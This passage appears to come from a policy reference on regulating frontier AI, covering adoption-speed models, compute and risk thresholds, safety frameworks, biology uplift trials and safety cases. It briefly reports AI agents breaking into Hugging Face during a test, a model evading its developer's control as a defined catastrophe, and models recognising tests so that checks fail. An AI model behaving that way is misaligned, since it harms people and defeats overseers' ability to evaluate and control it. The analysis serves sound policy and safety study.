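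In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, with an expected wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Under these assumptions, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

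Faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because that growth also makes a disaster more damaging and puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, where a short delay matters less. This holds only if the possible damage is large. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

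The 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk. They also assume that people learn at the same speed regardless of how much they use the technology, but acknowledge that early use might teach people about the dangers and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced that assumption about learning. In his model, people can discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and there is a 30% chance that it is. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 minus 1.2, or –0.2. But full use in the first period reveals whether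 AI is harmful. If society can then stop using it, the 70% chance of a benefit of 1 in the second period adds 0.7, which brings the total to 0.5 before discounting. A fairly pessimistic regulator should therefore allow AI in order to learn whether it is harmful.

Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, regulators who expect AI to be beneficial should slow down, while some who expect it to be harmful should still allow a little use to learn from it. If laboratories can discover the harm, nobody needs to adopt AI to learn about it, and his model supports delay when adoption is irreversible. But he doubts that laboratories can reveal how millions of people will change their behaviour, for example how students will respond to AI in schools.

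His argument for speed also depends on harms showing up quickly enough for society to respond. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, two useful inventions that Business and Finance mentioned in a commentary on AI. Motorists had used leaded petrol for about 50 years when the EPA ordered the cuts that led to the *Ethyl* case.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) favour a course between these two. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise the developer may release the model only to a limited number of users, and the regulator then uses the results to approve it or order its withdrawal. They see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version of such a trial.

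They also explain why making developers pay for harm is not enough. Developers in their model are more optimistic than the regulator, so they underestimate the damages they will have to pay and release too much. A tax charged in advance could correct for this optimism, but the regulator cannot see what developers believe, and developers would pretend to be worried so they could pay less. A company that cannot pay for a huge disaster also has less reason to prevent one.

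Their conclusion depends partly on their choice to judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. The model therefore cannot show what happens if the regulator is too fearful and the developers are right. Their advice has also changed since the first version of the paper, in which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that testing or approval was not enough by itself and recommended combining mandatory tests with liability.

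| Model | How people learn about harm | Can they reverse adoption? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting, however little they use AI | Only in some sectors | Adopt slowly, starting where the least damage is possible |
| Gans | By using AI widely | Yes, in the case that favours speed | Adopt quickly unless harm is very likely |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Through a limited trial | Yes | Hold a trial if the risk is high, then approve or withdraw |

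Which model fits depends on the harm. The effects of chatbots on schoolchildren may become clear only through wide use. Schools can stop using a chatbot, although Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that this would be easy. Developers can learn at least something about an AI system's hacking ability before release, so there is little reason to let the public find out first. A regulator may therefore need to be cautious about one risk and permissive about another, even for the same system.

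Another assumption in all three models is that harm comes from use, so a technology nobody has adopted does no damage. That assumption fits fraud and misinformation well, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which limiting the number of customers would not have prevented. For such risks, the trial itself needs safeguards.

### The US decision to monitor open-weight models

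The US government faced this choice in 2024 over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, prepared the advice on these models that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had requested. After receiving 332 public comments, it considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

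NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would make evidence harder to gather, since researchers, regulators and companies learn from models they can examine. This is close to Gans's argument for learning through use.

Releasing a model's weights is about as irreversible as a decision about AI can be, because people who have downloaded them can keep them, share them and remove the safeguards. NTIA recognised this and warned that evidence of a danger might arrive only after the model that posed it was public. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a single decision and say the regulator should allow it only if the expected benefits are at least as large as the expected harm. In practice, a developer can still run a limited trial first if it keeps the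 weights to itself until the trial ends.

NTIA proposed watching closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. These usually gain new abilities first, so watching them can give officials early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. The agency called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs and thresholds and prepare possible responses. In an example plan for weapons, they would track how much expertise someone would need to build one with a model's help, from doctoral level down to that of an average adult, and how easily that person could get the materials.

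The plan was sensible, but NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The government also needed enough time to act before open models caught up with closed ones. If open models catch up within a year and a new law takes two, a government that starts drafting when a closed model becomes dangerous will finish too late. Congress could avoid this by passing a law in advance that takes effect only when a warning sign appears.

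Political support for the plan weakened after President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the states did not clearly make up for this. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 18 reports by state AI committees gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and that their discussions of risk tended to be cursory.

The federal government returned to testing in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in June, and in August officials presented a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The framework asks developers to submit closed American models with leading hacking abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The review is voluntary, though executives thought skipping it would be risky. American open-weight models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier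 model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

Testing closed models first fits NTIA's idea of an early warning. But because of the exemption, officials may learn that a closed model is dangerous and still have no review in place when an American open model reaches the same capability. NTIA had recommended testing some open models before their developers released the weights. It also wanted the government to track biological and other risks, while models are chosen for this review by their hacking ability.

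The US has not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October 2026 that the US had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, despite two months of speculation that it might.

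## Setting compute, capability and risk thresholds

A regulator that decides to act must say which models its rule covers and how much danger it will accept. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, that triggers safeguards. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity, above which the regulator will not accept an activity. A developer can calculate the computation before training starts, but it has to test for capabilities and can only estimate risk. However, compute and capability are substitutes for risk, which is what the public cares about.

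### Computation

The computation needed to train a model depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

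California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same figure. So does Illinois's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10²⁶. California's law has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois will not require safety frameworks or audits until 2028.

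SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and lists criteria for the review. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. Outsiders can usually only estimate compute, but it would be even harder for them to establish the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet.

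Computation is still a weak measure of danger, and it is getting weaker. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which would put it below even the European threshold with no loss of capability. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with little computation.

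Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run. The California and New York laws count the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores), but not those used when the model answers questions. A developer could therefore get better results from a model below the threshold by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once.

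SB 53 also seems to leave a gap when two companies work on the same model. Suppose one uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and releases the weights, and another uses 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The total is above 10²⁶. But the law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation, and neither company fits that definition.

Efficient models may escape the rule, but many others will soon come under it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is lower, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the European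 Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also exempt more small, capable ones. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. SB 53 grants no similar power, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to be ready to replace both the threshold's value and the measure it is based on.

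### Revenue

The three state laws combine a computation threshold with a revenue test. Every frontier developer has some duties, but only "large" ones must publish a safety framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that about five to eight companies fell under SB 53.

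The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise $2 billion from investors and train a model with 10²⁷ operations before it had any sales. New York's original Act would probably have counted it as a large developer. The Act applied to companies that spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced the spending test with one based on revenue. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future, which might then require another law.

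### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Illinois uses almost the same definition but adds fraud to the list of crimes.

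Earlier versions differed more. New York's original bill set the limit at 100 or more people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. It also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a narrower standard than California's. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the limit at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and legislators later lowered it to 50. The vetoed SB 1047 used $500 million in damage instead of $1 billion. These numbers reflect how much harm legislators consider catastrophic, so no study of AI could show which is right.

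The wording around the numbers matters as much as the numbers. The harm must come from a single incident, so 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, totaling $2 billion, would probably not count. The laws' risk thresholds also specify how severe the harm must be but not how likely, because "foreseeable and material" has no number attached. A one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths would surely qualify, but the text doesn't make clear whether a one-in-a-million chance would.

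### From acceptable risk to dangerous capability

SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose them. A company might decide, for example, that a model needs stronger security and filters once it can help a novice through every step of making a known biological weapon. Such a threshold relates much more directly to the harm than a count of operations, but it doesn't account for how many people would try to make such a weapon, whether they could get the materials, or how well other defences work.

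*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible, which makes it hard to justify any particular level of safeguards. Such thresholds also work poorly for some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, which may not show up in capability tests. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks to get a fuller picture of potential harms.

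*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk threshold might limit by how many percentage points a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The paper argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly specify how much risk is too much, but are harder to evaluate reliably. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a more direct part in decisions.

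This procedure exposes the uncertainty that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised in forecasts of catastrophe, though it does not remove it. When a company publishes its assumptions about attackers and the risk it is willing to accept, outsiders can challenge each one. They would have little to check if the company announced only that a certain ability is too dangerous.

### Tolerances in aviation and nuclear power

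Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, as Ziosi and colleagues note. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is one in 100,000, ten times stricter than the American one.

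Britain treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

The American aviation limit is set per flight hour and the limit for core damage per reactor-year, so the aviation figure is 100,000 times smaller but not necessarily that much stricter. If aircraft flew 50 million hours a year at exactly the aviation limit, the type of failure it covers would happen once every 20 years on average. A hundred reactors at exactly the core-damage limit would average one accident a century. A threshold for AI also needs a unit. A limit for each model permits ten times as much total harm when there are ten models, while a limit for all models together permits the same total however many there are.

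Engineers can also support their estimates of very rare accidents with data on how often pumps, valves and other parts fail. No comparable record exists for people who try to misuse AI, and they change their methods when a defence works. A regulator can borrow a stated tolerance from these industries, but it cannot be as confident that a company has met that tolerance.

### A worked example

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year at a catastrophic crime, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The risk is then about one in 10,000 a year. A new model comes out, and 20% of the attackers use it. The regulator will accept an added risk of no more than one in 10,000 a year.

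The model affects 20 attempts, which together would carry a risk of 20 in a million without the model. If it multiplies their chance of success by m, it adds a risk of 20 × (m – 1) in a million. The tolerance for added risk is 100 in a million, so the model may make its users up to six times as likely to succeed. Researchers would then have to work out which abilities would have that effect, and those abilities would become the capability threshold.

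If the regulator limits the total risk to one in 10,000 a year instead, the answers change:

| Attempts a year | Risk without the model | Limit on users' success if added risk may be 1 in 10,000 | Limit on users' success if total risk may be 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 51-fold | 46-fold |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 6-fold | No increase |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5-fold | Already exceeded without the model |

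With 100 attempts, the existing risk already equals the limit, so any help the model gave attackers would push the risk over it. With 1,000, the risk would be ten times the limit even if the model were banned, and the government would have to reduce it in other ways, such as by controlling dangerous materials. A limit on total risk is useful to a government, which has such powers, but a developer can do little about attackers who don't use its model.

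The limit on added risk depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody knows for secret crimes. If a regulator knows only that there are between 10 and 1,000 attempts a year, it has to choose the 1.5-fold limit to be safe, and a small study could easily miss an effect of that size. The example also assumes that the model attracts no new attackers. If it drew in 20 people who would not otherwise have tried, the sixfold limit would fall to threefold.

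### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The added risk in the example is the model's marginal risk, and its size depends on the baseline. Focusing on marginal risk makes sense because, if anyone can find the same instructions in a library, a chatbot that refuses to repeat them protects hardly anyone. European transport regulation rests on a similar principle, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

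However, developers disagree on the baseline for measuring added risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that they variously use human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The same model can add little risk relative to one baseline and a great deal relative to another.

The state laws set part of the baseline by excluding harm from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is roughly what this reference calls a general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not settle how to judge a model that carries out part of an attack itself.

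If the baseline moves, standards can weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each lets its new model make attackers up to 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the other's latest model does. By the fifth release, attackers could be about 7.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start, above the sixfold limit in the example. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed.

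Some companies have explicitly allowed for such comparisons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. The argument for such a clause is that attackers will use the less protected model, so strict safeguards on the other one achieve little.

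That argument is strongest if the rival has released its weights, because nobody can take them back. It is weaker for a closed model, which the rival can still fix or withdraw. A regulator could require the rival to do so instead of letting everyone else match the lower standard. It could also freeze the baseline at a particular date and track the total risk separately.

### What developers have promised

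Most of these choices appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Many companies wrote theirs after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 developers promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and companies could define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, with input from their home governments where appropriate.

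In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 of these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most developers scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, developers usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. Most used phrases like "may consider" to reserve discretion over major steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revised frameworks contained weaker commitments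 than earlier versions, with no clear justification.

Developers could do better by using practices that already exist. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, such as audits and clear responsibility for decisions, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median was 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices combined would score only 39%. Companies can copy audits from other industries, but they may still have to develop reliable ways to estimate AI risks.

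The percentages describe companies' documents, not the safety of their models, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. SaferAI checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, and acknowledged that the scoring was partly subjective. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, and others, so a score shows how closely a company matches that proposal. The scores apply only to the versions SaferAI read. SB 53 now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, which should help outsiders see when and why a commitment has weakened.

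Developers have a reasonable case for flexibility. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while much about the technology is uncertain. A company that commits to one detailed test may find a year later that the test no longer measures anything useful. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

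These arguments justify freedom to change tests and safeguards. They are a much weaker reason to leave the risk tolerance undefined, because the amount of harm people will accept does not change with every new model.

### How the EU code handles acceptable risk

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific than the Seoul commitments. For each systemic risk, signatories define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, a developer may use other criteria but must justify them.

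Signatories must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before they go ahead with development or release. They must include a safety margin, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The margin allows for errors in the assessment, changes in the risk and safeguards that work less well than expected. In the worked example, the limit was a sixfold rise in attackers' success. If a developer's tests might show only half of a model's true effect, the developer should act when the tests show a threefold rise.

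The code does not state how much harm is acceptable, so a developer could choose a lax tier, measure its model accurately against it and stay well below it. The European Commission can object, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code and it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Its view of what is acceptable may therefore emerge case by case, with little of the reasoning made public.

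### Who should set the number

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies have to prove that they stay within it. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where companies mostly govern themselves. They note that governments have often set such limits only after an accident. The US, for example, introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung likewise think that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds.

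Developers know the most about what their models can do, so they are well placed to translate a tolerated level of risk into a capability threshold. But this knowledge is no guide to how much risk other people should have to bear. Ziosi and colleagues found that some frameworks, including Meta's and Anthropic's, also weigh a model's benefits against its risks. A company has a conflict of interest in doing this if it profits from the release while other people bear much of the risk.

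Governments may be reluctant to set a numerical risk threshold because few politicians want to announce an acceptable chance of mass death, and because a precise figure can make the risk seem better understood than it is. Some regulators do not depend on one. Drug regulators weigh each medicine's benefits against its harms, and Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed limits than on the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

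A similar duty could work for AI even where nobody can estimate a probability. But someone has to decide what is reasonable, and in a young industry the easiest comparison is with what competitors do. If competitors became less careful, the standard could fall with them. Even a rough numerical risk tolerance would make that decline easier to see.

Legislators have already made part of the choice by writing 50 casualties and $1 billion into law. They could also set the maximum acceptable probability of such an event, perhaps after consulting a panel of experts and members of the public. Developers would then derive capability thresholds from that limit and publish their assumptions, and the regulator would check them. The law would also have to specify whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together.

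## Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

Once a threshold exists, someone has to decide whether a model has reached it. AI help with biological weapons is a good example, because Anthropic has published several such decisions and researchers have run an unusually realistic trial of how much it helps beginners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, defines the company's two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts even a well-resourced team would now need to develop a new kind of weapon. Neither definition contains a number, so each decision depends on what counts as significant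 help or as replacing an expert.

### From test questions to a judgment

Question-and-answer tests are the easiest evidence to collect. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer planning tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. These results show that the model has a lot of knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge.

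Experts then try to get dangerous help from the model and rate its answers. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. When panels are this small and disagree this much, the choice of experts can change the result.

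A controlled trial measures more directly how much a model helps people, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of 8–10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The trial assessed written plans and did not include laboratory work.

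No formula combines these results, so the last step is a judgment. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. It judged in the card's summary that the model had reached the threshold, but concluded in the detailed section only that the model's capabilities "may cross" it.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus. They knew the goals but had to work out the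 methods and materials themselves. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not significant. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The available models included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored most virology experts on test questions. A model can therefore do very well on a test and still give beginners little help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

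Some other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

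### What the trial could not exclude

"No significant difference" means that chance could easily explain the gap between the groups. AI may still have had an effect, because a trial with only nine successes is compatible with a wide range of effects.

We can work out that range from the counts. At the 95% confidence level, the AI group's four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, and the internet group's five among 76 with about 3% to 14%. The observed difference is –1.4 percentage points, and combining the two ranges by Newcombe's method, a standard one, gives an interval from about –10 to +7 points. A rise of 7 points would have doubled the internet group's success rate. Hong and colleagues express the same uncertainty as a ratio, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

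They also calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, and to detect a 1.5-fold rise it would need about 1,100. Each participant would have to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the threshold. In the worked example on deriving thresholds, a regulator could tolerate a sixfold rise in attackers' success if there were 100 attempts a year, but only a 1.5-fold rise if there were 1,000. Taken at face value, the trial's results rule out a sixfold rise but not a 1.5-fold one.

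The trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since, so its relevance to newer models is limited. Better models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back when they chose materials. They may help less with manual skills, which people seem to learn more easily from a video. Users are also getting better at working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that a model from late 2026 is safe. However, no comparable trial has shown that newer models help beginners.

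### Two rules for the same evidence

A regulator could require safeguards only when someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or whenever nobody can rule it out. The trial shows how much this choice matters:

| Rule | Decision based on the trial |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards if the trial shows that AI helps | No safeguards |
| Add safeguards unless the trial rules out a sixfold rise in success | No safeguards |
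| Add safeguards unless the trial rules out a doubling | Safeguards |
| Add safeguards unless the trial rules out a 1.5-fold rise | Safeguards |

Anthropic used the "cannot rule out" rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company was "unable to rule out" that the model gave enough help to need its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. A month later, participants in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4, among other models. The trial did not show that the safeguards were necessary, but it would not have let Anthropic rule out a doubling either.

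These rules also give developers different incentives. A developer benefits from small, weak studies, which seldom find anything, if the regulator has to show danger, but from large, careful ones if the developer has to rule danger out. This is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, because they run most of the tests.

A rule that requires safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" an effect needs to specify how large an effect the developer must exclude. No study can exclude every possible effect, so without that limit the rule would require safeguards for every model. It would then rest on the kind of theoretical uncertainty that the WTO's Appellate Body refused to accept as a reason for banning beef.

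### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was routinely treating its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, and the harder decisions were about CB-2. In June it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. On 1 September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Its reasons included the model's few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

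One of Anthropic's own exercises complicates this conclusion. Five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists and the model to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. The model therefore went some way towards replacing scarce experts, which is the ability that CB-2 is about. However, the specialists still noticed problems that the model missed, and defending crops is a different task from designing a weapon.

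Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, also treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic still gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as its recent Fable models. It had also restricted who could use Mythos 5.1 for sensitive biological research after deciding that the model was below CB-2. In both cases, Anthropic acted on part of the risk without finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

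In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), agreed but asked what result would have changed the decision. It quoted Anthropic's finding that no team's plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders also estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 less than two months earlier. The time estimate had risen by almost 80% while feasibility scores stayed low, and without a rule set in advance, a developer can give more weight to whichever measure it prefers.

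Mowshowitz expects that a model, or a new way of using one, will eventually bring a sudden change, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". His doubt seems justified. Comparing each model with the last works well while progress is gradual, but the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 might not disappear one at a time. If someone found a way around them after release, the danger would increase without a new model to test. Before running the tests, a developer could at least name the score that would trigger stronger safeguards, and set it some margin below the level it considers dangerous.

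### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has the burden of proof, so if it can't support the argument, it isn't allowed to proceed, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

For biological weapons, the main claim might be that releasing a model would not raise beginners' chance of success by more than the tolerated amount. A developer could support it by showing that the model can't give that much help. If it can't show this, it has to show that its safeguards are good enough, with evidence that filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that users can't easily get around the filters, that thieves can't steal the model's weights, and that people with special access are who they say they are. A reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately, which is harder with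 a general statement that the risk is low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a similar structure, but for the risk that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own. One of its eight main claims is that unnoticed, severe harmful tendencies that appear in all kinds of situations are "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this one, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and tests of the finished models. In each of the four, the report rates the problem as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

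Several moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If both fail because the model recognises tests, adding the second check leaves the miss rate at 20%.

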